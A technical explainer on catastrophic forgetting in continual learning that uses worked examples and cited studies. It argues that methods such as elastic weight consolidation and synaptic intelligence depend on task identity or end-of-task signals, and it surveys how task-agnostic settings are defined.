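# Continual learning without task labels: why most methods against forgetting depend on task identity

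## How a network loses what it learned earlier

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, with little or no access to the earlier data. A neural network that has learned one body of data well tends to lose what it learned when it then trains on another, sometimes within a few dozen updates. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. Many methods reduce it, but most require outside information about which task an example belongs to, or about when one task ends and the next begins. A task is any portion of the data that the researcher treats as one learning problem.

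McCloskey and Cohen discovered the problem in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 addition facts that involve a one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then taught it the 17 facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that the network's accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. People forget more gradually, as in an older experiment where volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of how people recognise items they have studied.

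Today's networks also forget what they learned earlier. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) describes a single run in which a network learned to tell two handwritten digits apart with 99% accuracy and then trained on a second pair, using the same two output units. Accuracy on the first pair dropped to about 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Presumably the network was applying the rule for the second pair to the first, mostly with the labels reversed.

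How much a network appears to have forgotten can depend on how it is tested. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models to label the sentiment of a text and then the topic of news stories. When the two tasks used different answer words, all three runs with one of the models, Pythia-410M, ended with no correct answers on sentiment. When the researchers counted only the two sentiment labels as possible answers, the same runs scored 63%, 78% and 81%, where guessing would score about 50%, so some of the old ability had survived. French recounts that Hetherington and Seidenberg saw something similar in early networks. Some, but not all, of the networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly.

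A network forgets an earlier task because it learns the tasks one after the other, not because it lacks the capacity to learn both. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

### Why a step on new data can undo old learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a given set of examples. Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

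This procedure uses only the examples in the current batch. Suppose a network has finished task A and is now training on task B. Let a be the gradient of A's loss, b the gradient of B's loss and η the step size. Each step changes the weights by −ηb. If the step is small, A's loss changes by about −η(a·b), where a·b is the sum of the products of the gradients' matching entries. A's loss therefore falls when the gradients broadly agree, making a·b positive, and rises when they oppose each other. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls these two cases synergy and interference. The method Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) checks the angle between the gradients before each step. Without such a check, as Ruscio and colleagues observe, nothing in the way training constructs the update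 determines the sign of a·b. The many small weight changes do not mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, although Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that they would.

When A is well learned, the weights sit near a minimum of A's loss, where the loss is almost flat, so a is close to zero and the formula above predicts hardly any harm. The harm then comes from curvature, which is how steeply A's loss climbs as the weights move away from the minimum. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) starts from this observation and concludes that, for a given movement of the weights, the network forgets less at a wide, flat minimum than at a narrow one.

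Kwapong tested the assumption that the old task's loss has almost no slope once the network has learned that task. In three setups where networks had reached 97–99% accuracy on the old task on average, the slope accounted for 10–35% of the estimated damage after twenty steps on the new task, and curvature accounted for the rest. In a small image network that had reached only 78%, the slope accounted for 57% in one version of the experiment and 23% in the other. The assumption is therefore reasonable only when the network has learned the old task well.

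### An example with two weights

Two weights, w₁ and w₂, are enough to show the mechanism. Let the losses be:

- Task A: ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²]
- Task B: ½(w₁ + w₂)²

Task A's loss reaches its minimum, zero, only at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1). The loss rises steeply as w₁ moves away from 1 (curvature 10) but very little as w₂ does (curvature 0.1). Any pair of weights that sums to zero solves task B.

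Training on A brings the weights to (1, 1). The network is then trained on B alone with plain gradient descent. B's gradient has the same entry, w₁ + w₂, for both weights, so they always move by equal amounts. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes them to (0.8, 0.8), the second to (0.64, 0.64), and later steps continue along the diagonal towards (0, 0). At (0, 0), B's loss has fallen from 2 to 0, but A's loss has risen from 0 to ½(10 + 0.1) = 5.05, with 5 of that due to the change in w₁.

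Most of this damage was avoidable. The point (1, −1) also solves B perfectly, and A's loss there is only 0.2. Of all the solutions to B, the one at roughly (0.98, −0.98) has the lowest loss on A, 0.198, which is about a twenty-fifth of A's loss after gradient descent. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, illustrate the same situation with a pair of loss maps, in which ordinary training on the second task ends at a point with high loss on the first, although another point has low loss on both. Real networks should have many such points. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced a protective method called elastic weight consolidation, argues that so many weight settings perform equally well that some solution of the new task probably lies close to the solution of the old one.

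A longer move can cause less forgetting than a shorter one. In the example, (1, −1) lies 2 units from the starting point and (0, 0) only 1.41, but the longer move does far less harm because it runs almost entirely along the direction in which A's loss is flat. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) derives an upper limit on forgetting from the largest curvature and the distance moved. Here the limit is 10 for (0, 0) and 20 for (1, −1). Both limits are correct, but they rank the two solutions in the wrong order.

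The solution of B nearest to (1, 1) is (0, 0), so keeping the weights close to (1, 1) would not change which perfect solution of B the network reaches. Taking into account that w₁ matters a hundred times more to A than w₂ does would change it. A method has to get this information from A's data and record it while those data are still available, and the obvious time to do so is when A ends.

### Stability, plasticity and how to measure them

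Even the best solution of B makes performance on A slightly worse, because no setting of the two weights solves both tasks exactly. This conflict is an instance of the stability–plasticity trade-off. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) defines plasticity as the ability to take in new knowledge and stability as the ability to retain old knowledge while doing so. Freezing every weight would give perfect stability but no learning. At the other extreme, a network trained with no protection against forgetting learns new tasks best, and penalties meant to preserve old tasks reduce that ability, according to experiments in the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023).

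Researchers usually compare a method against two baselines. The lower baseline is sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each portion of the data in turn with no protection against forgetting, as in the example above. The upper baseline is joint training, which trains on all the data at once. In the two-weight example, joint training minimises the sum of both losses and leads to weights of about (0.98, −0.80), where A's loss is 0.16 and B's is 0.02.

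Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compared joint training with sequential fine-tuning on handwritten digits that were introduced two at a time. In the final test, the network had to choose among all ten digits. Joint training reached 98.2% and sequential fine-tuning 19.9%, almost exactly what a network would score if it always got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong.

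A single final score does not reveal where the accuracy went. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training and arranging the results in a grid. Here is an invented one for three tasks, showing only the tasks the model has already met:

| Test accuracy after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 94% | 92% | – |
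| Task 3 | 60% | 70% | 95% |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, here 75%. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting as a task's best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy. This is 94 − 60 = 34 percentage points for task 1 and 92 − 70 = 22 for task 2, so the average forgetting is 28 points. Task 3 has no earlier score and does not count. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a slightly different measure, backward transfer, which is a task's final accuracy minus its accuracy right after training on that task. It is −30 for task 1 and −22 for task 2. The figure for task 1 leaves out the four points that the task gained while the network was learning task 2.

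Average accuracy and forgetting can each mislead when reported alone. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note that a model that has forgotten the first of two tasks, scoring 0% on it and 100% on the second, has the same average accuracy as a model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second because it learned nothing new. A model that never learned a task gets a perfect forgetting score on it, because it has no learned accuracy to lose. To measure this failure to learn, Chaudhry and colleagues add intransigence, which is a jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual learner's accuracy on it.

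All of these measures need the columns of the grid, so whoever runs the test has to divide the data into tasks, even if the learner gets no information about the division.

### The usual benchmarks and the families of remedies

Three benchmarks are common. Split MNIST divides MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. Permuted MNIST uses all ten digits in every task but rearranges the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Split CIFAR-100 divides the 100 classes of a collection of small colour photographs, commonly into ten tasks of ten classes.

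The scrambling goes back at least to *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), which used a single pair of such tasks. According to van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, researchers now consider Permuted MNIST too artificial and use it less. The two split datasets remain common, partly because they are easy to make from data researchers already have.

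As for remedies, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi sort them into six families:

- Replay mixes examples of earlier data, real or synthetic, into the new training data.
- Parameter regularization discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks.
- Functional regularization discourages changes to the network's outputs.
- Optimization-based methods alter the way training lowers the loss.
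- Context-dependent processing, which overlaps with what De Lange and colleagues call parameter isolation, reserves parts of the network for particular tasks.
- Template-based classification keeps a template for each class and assigns an input to the class whose template suits it best.

Researchers developed many of these methods on streams with sharp breaks between tasks. Some methods perform essential steps at each break, such as saving a copy of the model, and have no set time to perform them when the stream has no breaks.

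## Task identity, task boundary and what a learner can be told

Whoever sets up a continual-learning experiment decides how much the learner finds out about the way the data divide into tasks. This involves four separate choices:

- **Task identity in training:** whether each training example comes with the index of its task.
- **Task boundaries in training:** whether the learner receives a signal when the data switch from one task to the next.
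- **Task identity at test time:** whether the test examples come with that index too.
- **Shared outputs:** whether all tasks use the same output units, called a head, or each task has a head of its own.

Task identity and task boundaries are easy to confuse because, in the usual benchmarks, a learner can work out either one from the other. If tasks arrive in blocks and every example has a task number, a change of number marks a boundary. A learner that receives only boundary signals can number the tasks by counting, provided no task ever returns. In less orderly streams, having one kind of information doesn't always provide the other. When an old task returns, a boundary signal shows that the data have changed but not that the learner has seen this task before. If one task gradually replaces another, every example can still have a task number even though there is no single moment when the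 tasks switch.

### Three settings, three test questions

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias classify continual-learning problems by the function that the model has to learn. They write "context" where most authors write "task", because the literature uses "task" in several senses. Let X be the set of possible inputs, C the set of contexts and Y the set of labels within a context. Their three settings are:

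- **Task-incremental learning, X × C → Y.** The model receives the input and the task identity, and returns a label within that task.
- **Domain-incremental learning, X → Y.** The model receives only the input and returns a within-task label. It does not need to work out the task, because all tasks have the same possible outputs.
- **Class-incremental learning, X → C × Y.** The model receives only the input and has to determine both the task and the label within it, which amounts to choosing among the classes of all tasks.

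The same data can serve for all three. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, show this with Split MNIST, whose five tasks are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. For an image of a 7, the three settings pose these questions:

| Setting | The model receives | Question | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image and the task (6 or 7) | Is it a 6 or a 7? | 50% |
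| Domain-incremental | The image | Is it even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | The image | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10% |

Whether two images belong to the same class therefore depends on the question. A 0 and a 2 are both "even" in the domain-incremental version but belong to different classes in the class-incremental one. The supplement to the 2022 paper by van de Ven and colleagues gives an example in which a model first sees cats and chickens and later dogs and ducks. The domain-incremental question is whether an animal is a mammal or a bird.

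In the domain-incremental setting, the model learns a single function from X to Y, which gives one answer per input, so the tasks must not require different answers for the same input. Suppose one task is to say whether a digit is even, a later task is to say whether it is below five, and both use the same "yes" and "no" outputs. The right answer for a 6 is "yes" in the first task and "no" in the second, so no model can do both without information about which task applies.

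Methods often use the task identity at the last step of the computation, to select which output units are active. The network gives each output unit a score. An active unit's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials over all active units, and an inactive unit's probability is zero. Suppose that for the image of a 7, the "1" unit scores 3, the "7" unit scores 2, the "6" unit scores 1 and the rest score far lower. In the task-incremental setting, only the units for 6 and 7 are active, and the network predicts "7" with a probability of 73%. In the class-incremental setting, all ten units are active, and the network predicts "1" with a probability of 67% from the same image and weights.

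Separate heads are only one way to use task identity. Van de Ven and colleagues trained a network with no other protection against forgetting on ten Permuted MNIST tasks. With a separate head for each task, it reached 79.3% accuracy, hardly better than the 78.9% with one shared head and no task identity. When they kept the shared head but used task identity to switch off a different random 60% of the hidden units for each task, accuracy rose to 90.6%. Some researchers call experiments "multi-headed" or "single-headed", but these terms describe the network's output layer and don't specify what information the learner has.

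The three settings also do not specify what task information the learner receives during training. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias note that in the task-incremental and class-incremental settings, researchers often provide task identity during training without saying so. For domain-incremental experiments, they recommend stating whether the learner receives task identities or boundaries during training.

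### A stream as a changing mixture

In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias wrote that their three settings no longer applied when a stream had no clear boundaries. The 2022 paper drops this restriction by separating the set of contexts, which fixes what can change in the data, from the stream, which fixes how it changes over time. The data arrive in portions e₁, e₂, and so on, and the learner has free access only to the current portion. The formula for example i of portion t is:

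eₜ[i] ~ Σ p(c, t, i) · D(c), summed over all contexts c

Here D(c) is the distribution of examples in context c, and p(c, t, i) is the probability that this example comes from that context. For each example, the probabilities add up to one across contexts.

In an abrupt change, one context's probability drops from 1 to 0 between two portions, and another's jumps from 0 to 1. In a gradual change, one probability falls while the other rises. A task recurs when its probability rises again after a period at 0.

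The supplement describes a stream of 10,000 batches of 128 images from Split MNIST, with both gradual and recurring change. The first 500 batches contain only the first pair of digits. Over the next 1,000, that pair's probability falls steadily from one to zero while the second pair's rises from zero to one, so a batch halfway through contains on average 64 images of each pair. The following 1,000 batches contain only the second pair, after which the third begins to replace it. The first pair begins to return at batch 8,500 and makes up all of the last 500 batches.

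Van de Ven and colleagues used all three test questions with this stream. In the task-incremental and class-incremental versions, the training images came with their context labels even though the stream had no sharp boundaries. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi therefore treat the type of stream and the type of test question as independent. They warn against confusing "task-based" learning, where the training data arrive task by task, with "task-incremental" learning, where the model is told the task at test time.

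The formula assumes a list of distinct contexts. If digits can be rotated by any angle, the contexts form a continuum, and the sum becomes an integral. As of 2024, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi knew of no systematic study of data streams with a continuous range of contexts.

### Four questions to ask of an experiment

Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, had already extended the three settings to streams whose changes nobody announces. They characterise an experiment by four questions:

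1. Are the boundaries between tasks well defined?
2. Does the learner know the task identity during training?
3. Does it know the task identity at test time?
4. Do the tasks share an output head?

The table gives the answers for the three settings as Zeno and colleagues define them, and for the two kinds of stream they added and tested on Permuted MNIST.

| Experiment | Defined boundaries | Identity in training | Identity at test time | Shared head |
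|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domain-incremental | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Class-incremental | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Abrupt, unannounced changes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual, unannounced changes | No | No | No | Yes |

Boundaries can be undefined in two ways, according to Zeno and colleagues. The stream may mix examples of two tasks for a while, as in the Split MNIST stream above, or the examples themselves may change, as when pictures of cheetahs slowly turn into pictures of cats. The second kind of change needs the continuous version of the mixture formula, because a mixture of cheetah and cat pictures contains no animal halfway between the two.

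The list's first question is whether boundaries exist, but none of its questions covers whether the learner is notified of them. The four answers are therefore the same for a learner that receives a signal at every switch, but no task identities, as for one that receives no signal. The difference matters for any method that has to save something when a task ends.

Zeno and colleagues add that accuracy also depends on how long each task lasts, how many tasks there are, whether the learner knows that number, and ordinary design choices such as network architecture. Some of these quantities lose their meaning without task boundaries. An epoch, for example, is one pass through all of a task's data, so it is undefined when the task has no clear beginning or end.

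### "Task-free", "task-agnostic", "boundary-agnostic" and "online"

Authors use these four terms inconsistently, so a label on a method or an experiment rarely settles what information the learner received.

**Task-free.** In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi and Kelchtermans (2018) dropped the requirement of known task boundaries for a learner that processes a stream as it arrives. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi use the term to describe a stream whose tasks may change gradually and may return, although the stream usually still has an underlying list of tasks. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) also includes gradual change, and adds that a learner without boundaries has no task identities either. This last claim does not follow, because the gradual Split MNIST stream had no sharp boundaries, yet its training images had context labels in two of the three versions.

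Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi list four meanings of **task-agnostic**: no task identity at test time, no task identity in training, no notice of task switches, and no underlying set of tasks at all. *GRID* (2025), on language models, defines "task-agnostic inference" only by the absence of task identifiers at test time. In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the term means that the learner does not know when tasks change. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an agnostic method makes no assumptions about the structure of future data. It argues that benchmarks made by splitting one dataset are fairly uniform, and that some methods rely on that uniformity even though they need no task labels.

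*Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning* (2020) uses **"boundary-agnostic"** for streams whose tasks have no well-defined boundaries. In *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, Lee (2024) uses it for a learner that has no information about boundaries, and "task-agnostic" for one that has no task labels. "Blurry" usually describes a gradual transition, but *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) uses it to mean that the learner does not know the boundaries, which could be true even if the switch is abrupt.

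**Online** most commonly means that the learner sees each example only once. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses this meaning and distinguishes task-based online learning, where each example has a task identity, from task-free online learning. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) instead introduces online learning as the alternative to "classic" continual learning, where methods can detect task boundaries. That comparison changes both how often the learner sees each example and whether methods can detect the boundaries. "Streaming" is a related term that generally means examples arrive one at a time.

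None of these conditions implies the others. A learner that makes a single pass through Split CIFAR-100 but is told when each new task starts is online but not task-free. Zeno and colleagues tested the reverse, making 300 passes through each Permuted MNIST task without signalling when the task changed. A researcher can also withhold task boundaries while training on a gradual stream, then supply the task identity with each test image.

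From here on, "task-agnostic" means that the learner receives neither identities nor boundaries, in training or at test time. "Task-free" is a near-synonym.

### Identity and boundaries as privileged information

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its own choices affect which data it sees. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, propose a protocol for such agents with three conditions:

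- **Task-free:** the agent receives no task identities or boundary signals from outside.
- **Non-episodic:** it lives through one uninterrupted run, with no resets that restore an earlier state or undo the consequences of its actions.
- **Online:** it keeps learning while it is in use.

This is another meaning of "online", since it lets the agent store an experience and use it again. Meinert and colleagues stress that none of the three conditions implies the other two.

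They treat identity and boundaries as distinct kinds of privileged information because the two help with different decisions. Identity helps the agent choose how to behave. A boundary signal indicates when to consolidate, that is, record what needs protection before learning continues. An agent that knows it is playing chess can select its chess skills, but it can't tell from this whether the chess phase is about to end.

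The protocol allows a person to tell the agent what outcome to aim for, provided that the instruction does not reveal an externally defined task identity or boundary. The agent may also divide its experience into tasks, as long as it infers the division from its own history.

Resets need their own condition because they can change the problem as well as signal a boundary. If a hidden reset refills a resource the agent has used up, a world with stable rules will look inconsistent to the agent. Meinert and colleagues therefore ignore whether the experimenter calls a run one episode or several. They count a boundary only if the system depends on its signal, or if the accompanying reset restores the state, allows repeated sampling or erases earlier consequences.

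Few of the methods they review meet all three conditions. Anand and Precup's PT-DQN does. It learned to control an agent in a simulated world during a single run while the rewards changed on a schedule the agent was not shown. 3RL meets the task-free condition only in part. Its policy receives no task identity and adapts using a memory of recent states, actions and rewards, but its replay keeps separate buffers for the current task and earlier ones, so someone has to tell the system when the current task ends. 3RL also uses ordinary episodes with resets.

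### When a withheld cue leaks

A learner may be able to recover the task index even when the data omit it. In class-incremental training, it can infer the task from the class labels if each task has its own classes. In Split MNIST, for example, a batch containing only 8s and 9s must come from the last task. The first batch with new labels also marks the task boundary.

Zeno and colleagues use this in what they call the labels trick. Ordinarily, all ten output units enter the loss at every step, so training on 8s and 9s pushes down the scores of the other eight digits, which are never the right answer. With the labels trick, only the units whose labels occur in the current batch enter the loss, as if the learner knew the task. At test time, the learner still chooses among all ten digits.

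The effect on Split MNIST, averaged over ten runs, was large. The table includes synaptic intelligence, a method from Zenke and colleagues that penalises changes to weights that earlier training relied on. It also includes Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that does not protect against forgetting.

| Method | Usual training | With the labels trick |
|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 19.71% | 37.52% |
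| Elastic weight consolidation | 19.80% | 37.98% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 19.67% | 58.44% |
| Joint training | 97.53% | – |

Elastic weight consolidation gained 18 points with the trick, but so did Adam, which has no protection against forgetting, so the improvement seems to have come almost entirely from the trick. Plain gradient descent with the trick reached 52.71%, not far below synaptic intelligence. All of these results are far below joint training. Zeno and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to testing, when the labels are absent and the model can still pick a digit from the wrong task.

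They argue that the trick does not change the setting, because every method already had the labels. They are right, so withholding task indices in class-incremental training hides very little from the learner when the classes do not overlap. Labels reveal less about the task in other streams. A batch from the middle of a gradual transition contains digits from two tasks, and in domain-incremental learning the labels are the same in every task. The stream in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* combines classes that belong to one task with classes that appear in several, so its labels give only partial information about the task.

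Class labels can also make it hard to tell whether a method is agnostic. Lee describes an experiment on Split CIFAR-10 as both task-agnostic and boundary-agnostic, but its replay draws equal numbers of stored examples from every task or portion of the data. That requires some record of where each example came from, which the labels could provide because the tasks have no classes in common.

The way test images are grouped can also reveal task identity. Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues (2020) call their method, *iTAML*, task-agnostic, although its training examples come with task labels. At test time it receives no task label, but it receives a group of images that all belong to the same task. For each image, the method finds the highest class score within each task. It adds up these scores for each task over the group and picks the task with the highest total. It then adjusts the network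 with a single training step on stored examples of that task and classifies the images among that task's classes.

Grouping images helps because errors on single images tend to cancel out. Suppose there are ten tasks, a prediction from a single image picks the right task 45% of the time, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Among 20 images, the right task gets nine votes on average and each wrong task only about 1.2. Rajasegaran and colleagues calculated that they needed 17 images for Split CIFAR-100 and three for a collection of celebrity faces to identify the task with 95% accuracy.

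With groups of 20 images, iTAML beat the best earlier method on Split CIFAR-100 by 21.3 percentage points. A method that classifies each image separately cannot use the fact that 20 images share a task, so this margin does not measure only better learning. The set-up lies between the task-incremental and class-incremental settings. It may suit a camera that stays in one place for a while, but not a service that receives unrelated images from many users.

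Tuning leaks a different kind of information to the learner, about data it has not yet seen. Researchers usually choose settings such as penalty strength by training on the whole sequence several times and keeping the value that works best over all tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues consider this a violation of the rules of continual learning, but acknowledge doing it themselves to give every method its best chance.

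Some streams add new classes at one point and new kinds of input at another, so they do not fit exactly into any of the three settings. In *Versatile Incremental Learning*, Park, Lee and Park (2024) study streams in which the next task may bring new classes, a new domain or both, and the learner is not told which. One of their benchmarks, iDigits, contains the ten digits in four domains, which they divide into 20 tasks of two digits each. Knowing that a batch contains 6s and 7s narrows down the task, but the batch could come from any of the four domains.

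One way to describe such problems is to give the context more than one dimension, as van de Ven and colleagues do in their supplement. In their example, one dimension is the pair of digits and the other is the angle of rotation. If the model has to name one of ten digits at an unknown angle, the problem is class-incremental in the digits and domain-incremental in the angle. iDigits has the same structure, with the domain in place of the angle.

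Results from one setting may not carry over to the mixture. On iDigits, elastic weight consolidation averaged 34.2% when tasks added only classes, 68.6% when they added only domains and 21.9% in the versatile version. The versatile version also had 20 tasks instead of five or four, which may account for part of the drop. Park and colleagues describe their setting as agnostic to class and domain, but the tasks still arrive one at a time with clear boundaries. Their method depends on these boundaries because after each task it records how far the trainable weights have moved. It then uses the record to steer later training away from the directions of dissimilar tasks.

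## The end-of-task signal in methods that protect weights or outputs

Many methods against forgetting do their essential work when a task ends. They store something about the finished task, and during the next task they add a term to the loss that penalises departures from it. Five well-known methods differ mainly in what they store:

| Method | Stored when a task ends | Penalised during the next task |
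|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | The weights, and each weight's importance to the loss | Moving important weights |
| Synaptic intelligence | The weights, and importances built up during training | Moving important weights |
| Memory aware synapses | The weights, and each weight's importance to the outputs | Moving important weights |
| Learning without forgetting | A copy of the network | Changing its outputs |
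| Variational continual learning | A probability distribution over the weights | Departing from that distribution |

### Elastic weight consolidation

While a network trains on task B after task A, elastic weight consolidation minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is B's ordinary loss, wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of A, Fᵢ is its importance to A, and λ sets how much A counts relative to B. The stored values wᵢ* are called the anchor. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* compares the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its anchor, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more.

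The importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. To compute them, the method labels examples from task A according to the network's own predictions. It finds how fast the log-probability of each example's label changes with each weight, squares this rate and averages over the examples. Near a minimum, this average matches the curvature of A's loss. Keeping only the diagonal leaves one number per weight and ignores how weights interact.

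The calculation uses the network's own labels because, as Zenke and colleagues point out, with the correct labels it would give zero at the minimum of a quadratic loss, however steep the loss is around it. The choice of labels may matter little in practice, since van de Ven and Tolias report that their results on MNIST hardly depended on it.

In the two-weight example, A's curvatures are 10 and 0.1, and training on A ends at (1, 1). With these curvatures as importances and λ = 1, the loss during B becomes

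½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²]

Its minimum is near (0.98, −0.80), where A's loss is 0.164 and B's is 0.016. Without the penalty, training ended at (0, 0) with a loss of 5.05 on A.

The protected solution matches the one from joint training because the penalty here equals A's loss. The penalty equals the loss only because A's loss is exactly quadratic, with no interaction between the weights. In a real network, the penalty approximates the old task's loss near the anchor and can be badly wrong further away.

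Equal importances would work much worse. If both weights had an importance of 5.05, the average of the two curvatures, they would move together and stop at (0.72, 0.72). A's loss there is 0.41, but B's is 1.03, about half its value before training on B. "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks", which introduced elastic weight consolidation, reports the same problem on Permuted MNIST, where a uniform penalty reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task.

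They also checked the importances directly, by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned an Atari game. Noise aimed mainly at weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly. However, noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise aimed mainly at low-Fisher weights. The method therefore underestimated the importance of some weights. In a replication with the same title as the original paper, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) still found much less forgetting than with unprotected training, though the method made learning new tasks slightly harder.

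The importances also depend on how long the network has trained. Suppose a network assigns probability p to one of two labels. For a weight in its last layer whose input is 1, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.24 when p is 0.6 to 0.0099 when p is 0.99. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that this kind of shrinkage is why they needed very large penalty strengths on Split MNIST, where two digits are so easy to tell apart that the gradients are tiny by the end of each task.

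### A single running penalty

For a third task, the original method adds another penalty, with B's importances and the weights at the end of B. The number of stored anchors and importances therefore grows with the number of tasks. Van de Ven and Tolias credit Huszár with the observation that a stricter Bayesian derivation leads to just one penalty, anchored at the most recent weights. Schwarz and colleagues turned this into online elastic weight consolidation, which keeps a running sum of importances. When task k ends, the method computes

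F̃⁽ᵏ⁾ = γF̃⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + F⁽ᵏ⁾

and replaces the anchor with the current weights. The factor γ is at most 1, and a smaller value makes the importance of older tasks fade faster.

One anchor can be enough because the weights at the end of B already reflect a compromise with A. In the example, B's curvature is 1 along each weight, so with γ = 1 the importances become 11 and 1.1, and the anchor is (0.98, −0.80). The original method would keep a separate penalty for A that still pulls w₂ towards 1, even though −0.80 is already a compromise between the two tasks.

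The diagonal also leaves out how the weights interact. In the example, B depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount does not harm B. The stored importances still penalize that change as if it did.

### Synaptic intelligence

Elastic weight consolidation needs a separate pass over the old task's data to compute the importances, whereas synaptic intelligence computes them during ordinary training. At each step, it multiplies the change in each weight by the negative of the gradient and adds the product to a running total, ωᵢ. This total is an estimate of how much of the fall in the loss came from changing that weight.

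These totals do not affect training until the task ends. The method then does three things:

1. It adds ωᵢ/(Δᵢ² + ξ) to the weight's stored importance Ωᵢ, where Δᵢ is the distance the weight moved during the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
2. It saves the current weights as the new anchor.
3. It resets ωᵢ to zero.

The penalty for the next task is c Σ Ωᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², where c sets its strength. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes ωᵢ as an integral from the start of a task to its end, so the calculation depends on when the task starts and ends.

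Suppose training on A in the two-weight example starts at (0, 0) and takes very small steps. Moving w₁ to 1 lowers A's loss by 5, and moving w₂ to 1 lowers it by 0.05. Each weight moves a distance of 1, so the importances are 5 and 0.05 when ξ is close to zero. The penalty has no factor of ½, so it again equals A's loss when c = 1.

Larger steps distort these values. With a step size of 0.1, the starting gradient of −10 moves w₁ from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the total becomes 10 instead of 5. Zenke and colleagues note that noise from training on small batches also tends to inflate the totals, so c usually has to be below 1. They used c = 0.1 on Permuted MNIST.

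On Split MNIST, Zenke and colleagues also used the end of each task as the signal to clear Adam's running averages of past gradients. They got better results by keeping these averages on Permuted MNIST.

Synaptic intelligence needs a boundary signal even though its importances build up continuously. If no signal ever arrives, Ωᵢ stays at zero, and the network trains exactly as it would with no protection.

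### Memory aware synapses

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures how much each weight affects the network's outputs rather than its loss. After training on a task converges, the method feeds examples through the network and computes the gradient of the squared length of the output vector for each example. A weight's importance is the average size of its entry in this gradient across the examples. Using the squared length means each example needs only one gradient calculation, however many outputs the network has.

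This measure does not fall to zero when all the network's outputs are correct. For example, suppose the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equals 2 for the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.1. The gradient of the squared output is then 12 for w₁ and 0.4 for w₂, whether or not 2 is the correct answer.

It also needs no labels. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that importance can therefore be calculated separately from training on the task, even with inputs from the new task. Aljundi and colleagues suggest using the inputs the system encounters in use. For example, a surveillance camera that always films from one position could protect only what it needs for that view.

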